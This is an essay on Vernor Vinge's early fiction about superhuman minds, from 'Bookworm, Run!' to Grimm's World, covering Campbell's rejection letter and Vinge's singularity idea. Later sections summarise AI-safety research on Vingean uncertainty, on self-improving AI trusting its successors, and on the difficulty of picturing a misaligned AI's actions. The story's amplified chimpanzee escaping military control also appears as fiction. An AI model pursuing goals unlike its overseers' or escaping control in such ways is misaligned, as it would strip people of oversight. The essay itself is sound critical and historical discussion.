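# Vernor Vinge's early fiction on intelligence enhancement, 1966 to 1981

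## Vinge's beginnings and "Bookworm, Run!" (1966)

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science fiction writer. He was a professor at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. His best-known work outside fiction is a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", his name for the point at which superhuman minds make the future impossible for us to foresee or understand. Such minds reason better than any human being, whatever their origin. Vinge had by then been writing stories about them for about thirty years. The early ones begin in 1966 with a story about a chimpanzee wired to a computer and end in 1981 with one about a circle of hackers. They all posed the same practical difficulty for Vinge, who had to write about somebody smarter than himself.

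Such a mind could come from artificial intelligence (AI) or intelligence amplification (IA). AI is intelligence in a machine, with no living brain as part of it. IA uses technology to raise the intelligence of a working brain, a person's or an animal's, for example by linking it to a computer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) guessed that IA would be much easier, since nobody has to work out from scratch what a mind is.

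Neither idea began with Vinge. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" in 1956. He took problem solving to be mostly selection, or picking a right answer out of many wrong ones, so a machine that could select on a larger scale would amplify intelligence much as an engine amplifies muscle. The last chapters of his *Introduction to Cybernetics* also cover "amplification of selection". In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work in very close partnership, with people setting the goals, framing the hypotheses and judging the results. In a 1965 paper on AI, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities,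 such a machine could design a better one than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

Vinge drafted "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, as a high-school senior. Ashby and Licklider were in print by then, but Good's paper was not. Its opening note, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, dates the first draft to April 1963, though Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the intelligence explosion argument to something Good wrote in 1959. There is no sign that Vinge had read any of them. In a 2001 introduction, which Barnes & Noble's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* page reproduces along with the whole story, he recalled having no technical knowledge of computers and half believing that nobody had written about a direct mind-to-computer link before. Poul Anderson already had, in "Kings Who Die" (March 1962), which Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating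 Change 2005*, named as the earliest such story he knew. Vinge came to see his 1960s outlook as a product of ideas that Licklider, Ashby and Good had put into circulation. Licklider's phrase "human-computer symbiosis" appears in the story, but the printed text dates from 1966, so Vinge could have added it in the four years after the first draft.

John W. Campbell bought the story for *Analog*, the leading American magazine for science fiction built on real science and engineering. He had edited the magazine since 1937, when it was called *Astounding*, and had shaped the careers of Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in the March 1966 issue. According to Biblio's *Analog* listing, the issue also included Anne McCaffrey's "The Ship Who Mourned", one of her stories about a woman wired into a starship as its controlling brain. Both stories involve a mind joined to a machine.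 "Bookworm, Run!" was Vinge's second published story, after "Apartness", which the British magazine *New Worlds* published in June 1965, but it was the earliest story he wrote that sold.

### How Norman thinks

Vinge had meant to write about the first man with a computer linked to his brain. The plot included preliminary experiments on chimpanzees. He described it at length to his younger sister, who told him it sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee story first and put off the human one, which Campbell later rejected.

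The story is set in 1984. The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, lives in the Labyrinth, four cubic miles of tunnels under two small towns in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where the US government hides thirty-one laboratories and bases. Surgeons have altered him so that he can speak clearly. He wears orange Bermuda shorts and would rather read adventure stories than study.

Norman does part of his thinking in his head and the rest in an optical computer. The computer is shaped like a huge cut gem, sits alone in a distant tunnel, and exchanges more than a billion bits a second with implants in his body. Dr. William Dunbar, the mathematician who works with him, had to program it to operate the way the chimpanzee's mind did, so that brain and machine would cooperate as closely as the parts of a single brain. This took so much programming that Dunbar's team connected the computer to a second one for help.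 The second computer, Files Central, holds all the US government's information, secret or otherwise, and the Library of Congress. By some accident, nobody disconnected the two machines afterward.

The planned experiment links a chimpanzee to the gem computer, which makes him about as bright as a child. He later starts reading the contents of Files, which is not part of the experiment, and gives himself away by getting straight A's. By then he has learned from Files that the penalty for unauthorized use of its most secret material is death, and he runs for Canada.

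Dunbar compares Norman's recall to an eidetic, or photographic, memory. When Norman wonders about something, his subconscious searches his copy of Files, and within a tenth of a second he "remembers" the answer. At first he can't control what he recalls. He glances at an army truck and gets its contract number, a secrecy warning and part of the maintenance manual. At a hidden exit that opens only to the right spoken reply, he tries to recall the password and instead gets a National Security Agency report on the mathematics of passwords. His recall also includes fiction. As he lowers himself into a swamp, he suddenly finds himself in a scene from a thriller in which a tentacle drags a swimmer under.

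Having the facts does not give Norman the skill to use them, either. He knows the stalling speed of a Piper Cub and can recite the takeoff instructions, but he stalls the plane into a pond. Similarly, Files contains every textbook, but a page on differential equations is no use to someone who has only got as far as algebra, so Norman would have to learn the preliminaries in order, like any other student. He would learn them much faster, because he could switch to another book's explanation whenever he didn't understand one. Dunbar guesses that he could get well into calculus in a couple of hours. This is a careful distinction for an author of seventeen or eighteen to draw. Lieutenant General Alvin Pederson, the Labyrinth's commander, sees at once that it makes Norman more dangerous the longer he keeps the data.

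Norman hitches a ride to Marquette, on Lake Superior, and walks in on two Soviet spies, hoping they will smuggle him over the border. Soldiers fire a nerve gas called PAX through the window. PAX takes away the power to resist suggestion, and when Norman tells the spies to boost him through a trapdoor, they say "Yes, sir" and do it. Norman keeps his own will. He jokes that "I'm not all here", which is also literally true, since the gas can act only on the part of him that is in the room. Pederson later worries that a truth drug might fail on Norman for the same reason. Vinge leaves another explanation possible, since about one person in two hundred resists a normal dose of PAX.

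The split between brain and computer that saves Norman from the gas also causes his collapse. Dunbar has told Pederson, out of Norman's hearing, that the chimpanzee cannot get much more than fifteen miles from the Labyrinth and stay sane, because the signal delay would upset the coordination between the two. Norman has never considered this, and he goes too far while running along an enormous loading pier. Vinge shows the collapse in the prose. Passwords, missile coordinates and a line from a vampire story run into each other, then the words fill up with digits, and then there are only ones and zeros. Just before that, Norman remembers "I'm not all here" as the answer to what is wrong with him, but he can no longer work out what it means.

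Norman is the viewpoint character for much of the story. Vinge can manage this because Norman, despite his immense knowledge, has a child's worries and, in Dunbar's estimate, the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. Norman out-reasons the whole American security apparatus once, when he concludes that the Soviets must have a serious spy ring in the area. Vinge supplies a little of the political inference and calls the rest a hunch, in which many small details "crystallize" and Norman simply knows. That is probably how it would feel from inside, and it also spares Vinge from having to write out the reasoning.

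### The numbers

Vinge gave his characters figures, and most of them hold up. Pederson reports that Files normally supplied about 10¹⁰ bits a day to all its users. Six weeks before the escape the traffic began to climb, passing 10¹² bits a day within ten days and then reaching 10¹⁴. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the peak works out at

10¹⁴ ÷ 86,400 ≈ 1.2 billion bits per second.

Dunbar's figure for the link between Norman and his computer is "more than a billion", the same order of magnitude as the several billion that the Signal Corps equipment can handle. These are separate channels, though. A copper cable carried the data from Files to the gem computer, and a wireless link joined that computer to the chimpanzee. This difference matters to the plot, because one of Pederson's first moves is to have the cable cut, which gains him nothing since Norman already has his own copy of the data.

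That copy comes to almost 10¹⁵ bits, which Pederson says is the total content of Files. This is about 125 terabytes. At the peak rate the transfer would take ten days, well within the six weeks. A handful of large hard drives can now hold as much, and a good household fiber line can carry 1.2 billion bits a second. Connecting the store to the brain is harder. In 1993 Vinge thought a connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, roughly a thousandth of what Norman's implants carry, and only if someone could place a huge web of electrodes with extreme precision.

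The distance limit is the weak part of the story's science. Fifteen miles is about 24 kilometers, which light covers in 80 microseconds. Dunbar says only that the signal goes no faster than light, and Pederson partly reveals that it uses neutrinos, which travel at almost that speed. The round trip takes 160 microseconds, about a sixth of the millisecond that a single nerve impulse lasts. That delay should not affect a brain that copes with delays of many milliseconds between its own regions. Norman would have to be about 3,000 kilometers away for a delay of ten milliseconds each way. Dunbar compares the problem to talking by radio to a spacecraft, but the lag in that case is seconds or minutes.

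On a more charitable reading, the "time-lapse corrections" that Dunbar says were built into the program may have covered only short ranges. At a billion bits a second, an uncorrected delay of 80 microseconds puts the stream 80,000 bits out of step. The limit would then be an engineering fault that a better design could remove, and we couldn't infer from it how far apart the pieces of a mind can be. This matters for the argument that follows because the limit stops Norman.

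### Dunbar against Pederson

Dunbar and General Pederson first clash while Norman is still loose. Dunbar thinks the general is overreacting. He argues that Norman is loyal, that he was always going to receive large amounts of data, and that the situation is no one's fault. Pederson replies that this is the problem, because a situation that is no one's fault is beyond human control. He sees the project as taking control from people and handing it to others.

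Pederson and Dunbar argue at Norman's hospital bed. Pederson says he will do everything he can to keep the technique from ever being tried on a human being. Dunbar, appalled, argues that there is now so much knowledge that no one can become skilled in more than two or three fields. The rest sits in electronic storage, and nobody will ever connect ideas from different fields if no one person knows both, but a person joined to a computer could.

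Pederson does not dispute the benefit, but he points out that in under six hours Norman, an experimental animal, escaped from the most secure post in America, eluded a large armed force and found a spy ring that everyone else had missed. He says they caught Norman mostly by luck, and that with more time Norman would probably have deduced the distance limit and got around it. The general also argues that people cannot outthink something that is by definition smarter than they are. Everything therefore depends on who gets the treatment first, and if that person is even slightly unstable, the result could be the "death or domestication of the entire human race". He cites an old saying that the only truly dangerous weapon is a man. Pederson says he is against arms races, and on that view Dunbar has made the first advance in weaponry in a hundred thousand years.

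Then his aide calls to report that interrogators have broken into the blocked memories of one of the captured spies. The Soviets have wired a dog to a computer in caves under the Urals, and the dog can talk. One of their leaders plans to use the process on himself once they have fixed its problems.

Pederson abandons his position within a few lines. He remembers the fusion pack, a cheap source of unlimited power that an inventor named Bender produced four years earlier and that wrecked the world's economies. He sees the same sequence again: an invention, an analysis of its dangers, an attempt to suppress it, and the discovery that suppression does not work. Dunbar's invention is worse than Bender's because it increases the capability for invention itself. This is close to the feedback in Good's intelligence explosion, though Vinge gives the idea only one sentence. Left with the "certain disaster"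 of a Soviet dictator with superhuman intelligence and the "probable disaster" of getting there first, Pederson chooses the second.

Pederson's framing leaves him no choice, because if one option is certain to end in disaster, any chance of escape makes the other better. His argument depends on that certainty, which the story gives several reasons to doubt. The Soviets have so far amplified only a dog. Their government holds the area around Moscow and five or ten missile bases, with hostile armies approaching from both sides. If their system resembles Dunbar's, the amplified dictator could not travel more than fifteen miles from his computer, and Pederson himself has said that, with enough time, the Army might be able to jam the signal. The dictator would still be dangerous, because he would have missiles and be clever enough to start on the distance problem right away. But disaster would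 be likely rather than certain, so Pederson would have to compare two risks, which he never does.

It also brings back options that he skips. He could sabotage the caves, help the armies already marching on Moscow, or play for time. His own precedent supports playing for time. The government failed to suppress the fusion pack but slowed its spread by rationing it for about three years, though a black market developed. The president lifts the limits on the day of Norman's escape, and customers in a Marquette bar argue over whether the rationing saved the country or starved it.

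Vinge came to agree with the general on the main point, though. In 1993 he wrote that laws against such technologies merely ensure that "someone else will get them first". In a 2005 talk he repeated that bans are probably futile, and listed a military arms race among the ways things could go very badly. He also gave an answer that does not occur to Pederson. Because secret military research on IA will go on regardless, he argued, public research should be encouraged and as many people as possible should benefit from it. That would make it somewhat less important who goes first. Vinge's friend Mike Gannis had told him that he would trust only himself to be first.

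Norman's capture must count to some extent against General Pederson's claim that a smarter mind cannot be beaten except by a lucky accident, since ordinary soldiers have just beaten one in an afternoon. Luck was only part of the reason. The Army sealed off Marquette, covered it with high-resolution cameras, and found him. Dunbar had correctly predicted that Norman would soon be ill from the cold, and he knew about the distance limit when Norman did not. Nobody outthought the chimpanzee, but his pursuers had numbers and equipment, and they knew his weaknesses because they had built him. By definition, people can't outthink a smarter mind, but it doesn't follow that they can't beat one.

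Still, Norman is a very weak test case. He is a child who has had the data for six weeks. He hitchhikes in Bermuda shorts in a cold drizzle, resolves to act dull, and forgets to as soon as the driver calls him a monkey. Even so, before anyone suspected him, he had erased his computer's location from Files, which held the only blueprints of the tunnels. That removed the surest way of stopping him. An adult with the same equipment, some patience and a reason to be careful would have looked for the other weak points too. On balance, the episode supports Pederson's fear more than it supports his reasoning.

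### Reception

Campbell liked the story enough to include it in *Analog 6*, his 1968 anthology of stories from the magazine. Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!* page lists later reprints in Vinge's 1987 collection and in *The Ascent of Wonder* (1994), a large anthology of hard science fiction.

The critic Algis Budrys reviewed *Analog 6* in *Galaxy* for October 1968. He called the story a "collection of mismatched plot cliches" but memorable, and compared Norman to the hero of Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon", whose intelligence rises after surgery and then fades. Rich Horton, discussing the column in Black Gate's *Galaxy, October 1968*, recalls only that Budrys wasn't too impressed. The charge of cliché is fair for the talking doors and the bumbling spy, but some of the cliché is deliberate. Norman bases his escape plan on adventure novels, and his scheme of posing as a double agent fails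 as soon as he meets a real one.

Reviewers of the reprints were unenthusiastic. The *Science Fiction & Fantasy Book Review Annual* for 1988 said it reads like an early story, and *Publishers Weekly* called it "quite dated" in 2001. Readers who came to it through Vinge's later work have liked it much more. The Alexandrian describes it as the story of someone who gets Google plugged straight into his brain, and finds in it an argument that intelligence, past a certain point, grows explosively. This reads Vinge's later ideas into the story, where Norman's knowledge grows by a known amount, the contents of one library, and then stops growing. The same reviewer can't make sense of the idea that cheap fusion would cause a depression, but a man in the bar partly explains it when he says that anyone with a fusion pack and some electric motors would hardly need to buy anything except food.

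In a tribute written when Vinge died in 2024, Hugo Book Club Blog contrasted "Bookworm, Run!" with earlier fiction about cyborgs. It said those stories had mostly given their characters stronger bodies or doubts about who they were, while Vinge asked what it would be like to think better. Anderson's "Kings Who Die" should probably share the credit for this. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on Vinge, updated in January 2026, does not mention "Bookworm, Run!" but singles out another early story, "The Accomplice" (1967), for foreseeing a computer-generated film of *The Lord of the Rings*.

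## The sequel that John W. Campbell rejected

Vinge meant to write the "important" story, about a human being, once his story about a chimpanzee had made him famous. He never wrote it, and in his comments after "Bookworm, Run!" in the 2001 collection, which Barnes & Noble reproduces, he says only that he once tried "something similar". Campbell rejected that attempt in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

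The rejected story may not have been a sequel. Vinge gives no title, plot or date for it, and nobody seems to have published the rest of the letter. The rejection presumably came after Campbell had bought "Bookworm, Run!". It can't be later than July 11, 1971, when Campbell died, according to the newspaper obituary that *John W. Campbell, Jr* quotes.

Vinge's account came at least sixteen years later. It was probably already in his collection *True Names ... and Other Dangers*, which Baen Books published in November 1987 (Author Wars, *True Names ... and Other Dangers*). Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* cites the passage to page 47 of that book, but uses the wording of the 2001 edition. Leggiere's *True Names...And Other Dangers* (1998) quotes a slightly different version of the lines that follow the anecdote, so at least those lines are older than 2001. Also in 1998, the AI theorist Eliezer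 Yudkowsky quoted a sentence that he placed in the second paragraph of page 47. The sentence is also in the second paragraph of the 2001 text, after a paragraph about Campbell's letter.

Other wordings circulate. *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a web note from 2005, quotes Campbell, without a source, as saying "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!" It suggests he may simply have meant that Vinge couldn't sell the story to him. That is quite possible, because Vinge was in his twenties at most, and telling a young writer that nobody could have done it is a kind way to turn down a story that doesn't work.

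### Why nobody could write it

The two sentences that survive give no reason, but the argument behind them is usually taken to be something like this:

1. To show a character's mind convincingly from the inside, an author has to put the character's thoughts on the page, and so has to come up with them.
2. A superhuman mind has thoughts that no human being could come up with.
3. Authors are human beings.

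So no author can show a superhuman mind convincingly from the inside. *What is Vinge's principle?* defines "Vinge's Law" as the rule that fictional characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

The first premise is too strong, because authors can cheat. They can spend a week on a remark that the character makes in a second. They can look things up, or choose the solution first and build the problem around it, as mystery writers do. They can also report a conclusion and leave out the reasoning, as Vinge did with Norman's hunch about the spy ring. These methods let an author write a character who is quicker and better informed than the author is.

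An extra week probably doesn't get an author much further. In his 1993 essay, Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is like ours but faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that is better in some deeper way. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. The author's extra week only has the same effect as thinking faster, so it helps with weak superhumanity but not with strong.

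Campbell was talking about producing a superhuman mind's thoughts. People often confuse this with two other questions, whether we could predict those thoughts and whether we could understand them if somebody showed them to us.

Weak chess players can predict with great confidence that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, will beat them. But they can't always predict its moves, because then they could play just as well by making those moves themselves. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) uses a proof by contradiction to reach the same conclusion about superhuman AI.

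A thought experiment on Arbital makes this more exact. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you give each a 5 percent chance because you have no idea which it will choose. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance of beating RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than before, because it has probably found something you missed, whereas if RandomBlue makes one, you should expect to do better.

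General Pederson warns that we cannot outthink something smarter than ourselves. He can't predict what a dictator with amplified intelligence would do, only that the dictator would probably win.

There are exceptions. In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, anyone can learn perfect play, and then no opponent, however smart, can surprise them. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also notes that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to predict every move. That's right in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play.

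Understanding a thought is often much easier than producing it. A weak player can usually see why a champion's move was good after watching the next few. The Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions built from polynomials in several variables, is a more striking case. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can undo the first. The question had been open since 1939, but by July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", the mathematician Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. To check such a counterexample, you compute the determinant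 and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means no function could undo it. Not every superhuman thought need be so easy to follow, but some thoughts are very hard to produce and easy to check.

### Ways round it

Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or write about them as children or in disguise. His examples were Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom* for children and Campbell's own story "The Idealists" for disguise. He also suggested writing about the superman when he is senile, as an episode of the television comedy *Quark* had done to very amusing effect. He said Campbell had never mentioned this option to him, which implies that Campbell had suggested the other three, in the letter or elsewhere.

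Vinge gave no example for "offstage", but the talking dog under the Urals in "Bookworm, Run!" is one. We never meet the dog, which the story's closing lines describe as "a very smart son of a bitch indeed". Norman is a child, so Vinge had used two of these methods before Campbell turned him down. Writing about a child goes back at least to J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which is about a boy. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily, says the novel is generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence.

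None of these methods refutes the argument. If the superman is offstage, the author doesn't have to supply his thoughts. If he is a child, senile or in disguise, he has a reason to say mostly ordinary things. The reader never meets the mind at full strength, which was the purpose of the "important" story. Vinge kept looking for better methods, first with Tatja Grimm and then with the amplified hackers of *True Names*.

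In Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025), James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's verdict silly, since Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA. I think this comparison mostly fails, because an author can describe a rocket without building one but can't show a character's brilliant remark without writing it.

 

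Harris makes a better point when he says that Campbell had already published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, whose hero belongs to a superhuman race. But that hero is nine years old when the novel opens and hides what he is for much of it, so van Vogt was using two of the methods on Vinge's list.

Harris would rather start from abilities that some people already have, such as eidetic memory, and imagine a little more. Daniel Keyes did roughly this in "Flowers for Algernon", which directly tests Campbell's claim because the whole story is told through the progress reports of Charlie Gordon, the man whose intelligence rises. Ryan Berger's *The Rat Race* (Reactor, 2024) highlights a scene from the novel version in which Charlie asks the head of the project about a new theory in the *Hindu Journal of Psychopathology*. The professor hasn't read it because nobody has translated it yet, and Charlie decides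 that the experts are frauds. Keyes shows Charlie's intelligence through a made-up journal, the professors' embarrassment, and the contrast with Charlie's earlier bad spelling, without inventing any new biochemistry.

This works, but Charlie only reaches the top of the human range, as Harris says. He learns faster and reads more languages than his professors, but a very gifted person could have had any of the thoughts Keyes gives him. Thomas Disch went somewhat further in *Camp Concentration* (1968), where prisoners on an intelligence-raising drug build a device for swapping minds. Disch didn't need to know how such a device could be built to write that they had built one.

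Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) is a harder test because it continues past the point where Vinge expected writers to stop. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge called it probably the most courageous walk into the singularity, following events from about the 2010s to the 2070s. He added that Stross had said that by the 2070s he was no longer seriously claiming to describe what such a world would be like. This suggests that a writer can follow amplified people for some distance, but with gradually less reason to believe the details.

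A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics raised a different objection. He accepted everything except the claim that the future would be unintelligible, because people "riding the curve of increasing intelligence" would understand it, and he intended to be one of them. Vinge agreed that the amplified would understand their own world, though "the likes of you and me" would not. This doesn't help a novelist, whose readers are not amplified, but it does qualify the larger claim, because whether the future is unintelligible depends on who is trying to understand it. Vinge's remaining worry was whether someone who rode the curve would still be the same person. He said he understood the zygote he grew from as well as it had ever understood itself, but he doubted that it understood him very well.

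### From a story problem to a claim about history

Vinge thought he had first used the term "singularity" at an AI conference in 1982, on a panel with the researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. He said there that human-level AI would shake the world, but that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible".

In January 1983, Vinge made the case in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The extract in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry compares the change to the center of a black hole. Vinge wrote that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible for writers, and that to set a story more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in between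 to slow things down.

In his comments on "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge made Campbell's letter part of this history. He wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He was looking back some twenty years later, in terms he didn't have in 1966. The story ends with Pederson's thought that the world would soon be "unimaginably different", which anticipates the later idea, but it contains no claim that extrapolation itself must fail.

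In 1993 Vinge suggested that science fiction writers had perhaps felt the first concrete impact of approaching superhuman intelligence, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it much sooner. He argued that progress would speed up because superhuman minds would create still smarter ones in less and less time. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity" decades earlier, but thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technological progress. Vinge considered the creation of minds greater than ours to be the essential part.

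The claim had grown considerably since Campbell's letter, as two versions of a comparison Vinge liked to make show. In the comments on "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge says that a bright person like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. In the Lightspeed interview, he says that Twain, arriving in the twenty-first century by time machine, would come up to speed in a day or two, but nobody could ever explain our world to a goldfish. The interview makes a much stronger claim because it is about understanding rather than prediction.

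Campbell's objection doesn't show that we couldn't understand a superhuman mind, since we may be able to follow a thought we couldn't produce. Unlike goldfish, people have language, so they can take an explanation one step at a time and write down what they can't hold in their heads. The goldfish comparison also presupposes the point in dispute, which is whether a superhuman mind would be that far beyond us or only as far as a chess champion is beyond a weak player. Still, checking one result is far easier than understanding a whole society of such minds, and they might not bother to explain themselves. Vinge had good reason to say that we couldn't forecast their actions in detail, and that alone would be enough to stop a writer of realistic science fiction.

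### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky came across the 1987 collection in a library. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading the sentence about the world passing beyond our understanding. He remembered thinking first that Vinge was right, and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He later co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

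Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the position of a weak chess player who becomes less sure of the opponent's moves, but more sure of the result, as the opponent gets better. Arbital explicitly presents this as a rejection of the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. Yudkowsky thus kept Vinge's point about prediction but dropped the comparison to goldfish.

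"Vingean reflection" is the same problem for a mind thinking about its own successor. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know what those thoughts will be, or they wouldn't need to have them, but must trust that the thoughts will be aimed at winning. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied the case of self-improving AI in a 2015 report, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the requirement as being able to trust that a future self is using its intelligence to pursue our goals, without predicting precisely what it will do.

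An AI in this position has to prove something general about its successor, for example that the successor will take an action only after proving that the action serves the goal, because it can't list the successor's actions and approve them one by one. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system that can handle arithmetic cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true, so an AI that reasons within such a system can't simply trust the proofs of a successor that uses the same one.

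*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents that improve themselves, still cites the 2015 report. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses Vingean uncertainty to explain why it is so hard to describe concretely what a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from ours, would do. Somebody writing such a scenario has the same trouble as a novelist with a superhuman villain, and a forecast of the outcome may deserve more confidence than a forecast of any step leading to it.

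## Grimm's World and two later Analog stories

Superior minds were only one of Vinge's subjects in the ten years after "Bookworm, Run!". "The Accomplice" (1967) is about an employee who steals computer time from his company to make an animated film. In "Conquest by Default" (1968), aliens who live without a government arrive on Earth long after nuclear war ruined its northern half. His second novel, *The Witling* (1976), explores how teleportation would work if it had to conserve momentum. But he returned to unusual minds in *Grimm's World* (1969), about a woman born cleverer than everyone around her, and in two 1972 stories, "Long Shot" and "Original Sin".

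### *Grimm's World*

*Grimm's World* began as "Grimm's Story", a novella of about 20,000 words that Damon Knight published in his anthology *Orbit 4* (1968). Knight also edited science fiction for Berkley Books, and he told Vinge he could get him a contract there if Vinge expanded the novella to book length. Vinge wrote a sequel and joined the two into a fix-up, the science fiction term for a novel assembled from shorter pieces. Author Wars lists the book as a 176-page paperback from October 1969, priced at sixty cents. According to The Alexandrian, it attracted very little attention.

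In the 1980s Jim Baen of Baen Books offered to reprint *Grimm's World*. Vinge revised both parts and wrote a new opening, "The Barbarian Princess", which *Analog* ran in September 1986. The enlarged book came out in July 1987 as *Tatja Grimm's World*. Author Wars' *Tatja Grimm's World* notes that the two older parts had first appeared "in a different form". Most reviews and summaries describe the 1987 text. The older parts seem to have kept their main plot, but a detail or phrase in the later book may not date from the 1960s.

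The setting is a planet with hardly any metal, where people are just beginning to do science. The crew of a huge barge sails around the world, printing and selling a magazine called *Fantasie*. The magazine is gradually moving from tales of magic to "contrivance fiction", the local name for science fiction. Tatja Grimm works on the barge.

The hero of the 1968 novella is Svir, a student astronomer who loves contrivance fiction. He owns a dorfox, a foxlike animal that can telepathically deceive people nearby. Tatja recruits them both to rescue the last complete set of *Fantasie* from the mad regent of Crownesse, who is about to destroy it. The rescue is a cover for her plan to take the place of a princess the regent has murdered. By the time Svir understands this, Tatja is on her way to becoming queen of a powerful country. In its review of the novella, Science Fiction Ruminations calls Svir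 too naive to see through her charms.

This partly gets around the objection in Campbell's letter. Vinge knew the ending before he wrote the beginning, so he could give Tatja a plan with two purposes and show Svir only one. Readers who trust Svir are fooled too, and give her the credit. But the plan doesn't require a superhuman mind, since a gifted con artist could have come up with it and Svir is easy to fool. Happiness Is Free SF's *Tatja Grimm's World, by Vernor Vinge* (2010) says of how Vinge represents her thinking, "Mostly he just finesses it, but does it pretty well."

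Tatja's loneliness is more convincing. She remarks that everyone she has met is incredibly stupid compared with her, and she begins to wonder whether people evolved on her planet or came from somewhere else. Vinge could write that complaint without inventing a brilliant thought for her. It also gives some idea of what it would be like to be her, which Svir can't tell us.

The 1987 opening gives this much more emphasis. In the excerpt on Macmillan's *Tatja Grimm's World* page, a ragged girl about six feet tall turns up at the barge, having apparently walked three thousand miles from the middle of the continent. Her reason was "something about finding people to talk to". Rey Guille, the editor of *Fantasie*, decides that she is "barely trainable" and lets his assistant talk him into hiring her as an apprentice proofreader. The woodcutters who found her say that around noon she stuck her staff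 in the ground and put her face close to the end of its shadow. They thought she was praying. Vinge doesn't explain, but she was presumably measuring the sun's height to help her work out how far north or south she had come.

That is a better trick than the one with Svir. It shows a mind at work and takes only schoolbook astronomy to follow, yet everyone in the room misses it, including an editor with a telescope in his office. But Vinge published it in 1986, after twenty years of practice, so it doesn't show how well he handled the problem in 1969. According to The Alexandrian's review, the new opening makes a big difference to the book because it establishes Tatja's story from the start, but viewpoint characters vanish between chapters. That may be a drawback of staying out of the main character's head, since the author needs somebody ordinary nearby to watch her, and the watcher can change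 when the plot moves on.

In the second of the 1969 parts, Tatja loses her advantage. A few years into her reign, her distant provinces rebel, and her battle plans only partly succeed. Jolle, a chemist turned general on her side, seduces her and takes command. He tells her that he and Profirio, the rebel leader, are both like her. According to Jolle, Profirio works for slavers who settled the planet with backward people and are waiting until there are enough of them to provide a regular supply of slaves. Jolle says he has come to stop him. Each man has wrecked the other's means of calling his spaceship, so both need the telescope in the rebels' mountains.

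In fact Jolle is the slaver. Tatja doesn't understand the signs until it is almost too late and a great many people have died. Profirio finally outplays Jolle at the telescope, and Tatja kills him.

Jolle has done to Tatja roughly what she did to Svir. He charmed her and told her a good story that hid another purpose. Her intelligence had protected her from such manipulation only because nobody around her was as intelligent. She also had a reason to believe him, since he was the first person she had met whom she didn't find stupid, and she must have badly wanted him to be honest.

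A less kind explanation is that the plot needed her to be wrong. Readers who spot the slaver before she does may find it hard to keep believing in her superiority. Her loneliness makes the mistake plausible, because clever people do believe what they want to believe. It also makes Vinge's job much easier, because he doesn't need superhuman intelligence to write a superhuman character's blunder. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Forgotten Novel About Scifi Publishers on Another Planet* calls some of the book's twists "a little clumsy", though it praises the novel.

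Tatja was born with her intelligence, so this isn't a story about IA, and most of what frightened General Pederson is missing. There is no process for her enemies to steal or develop first, and she has no way of making herself more intelligent. The danger depends on her character, and later on the characters of the two others like her. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction rightly calls her a misfit in her world, since she would presumably be much less remarkable wherever Jolle and Profirio come from.

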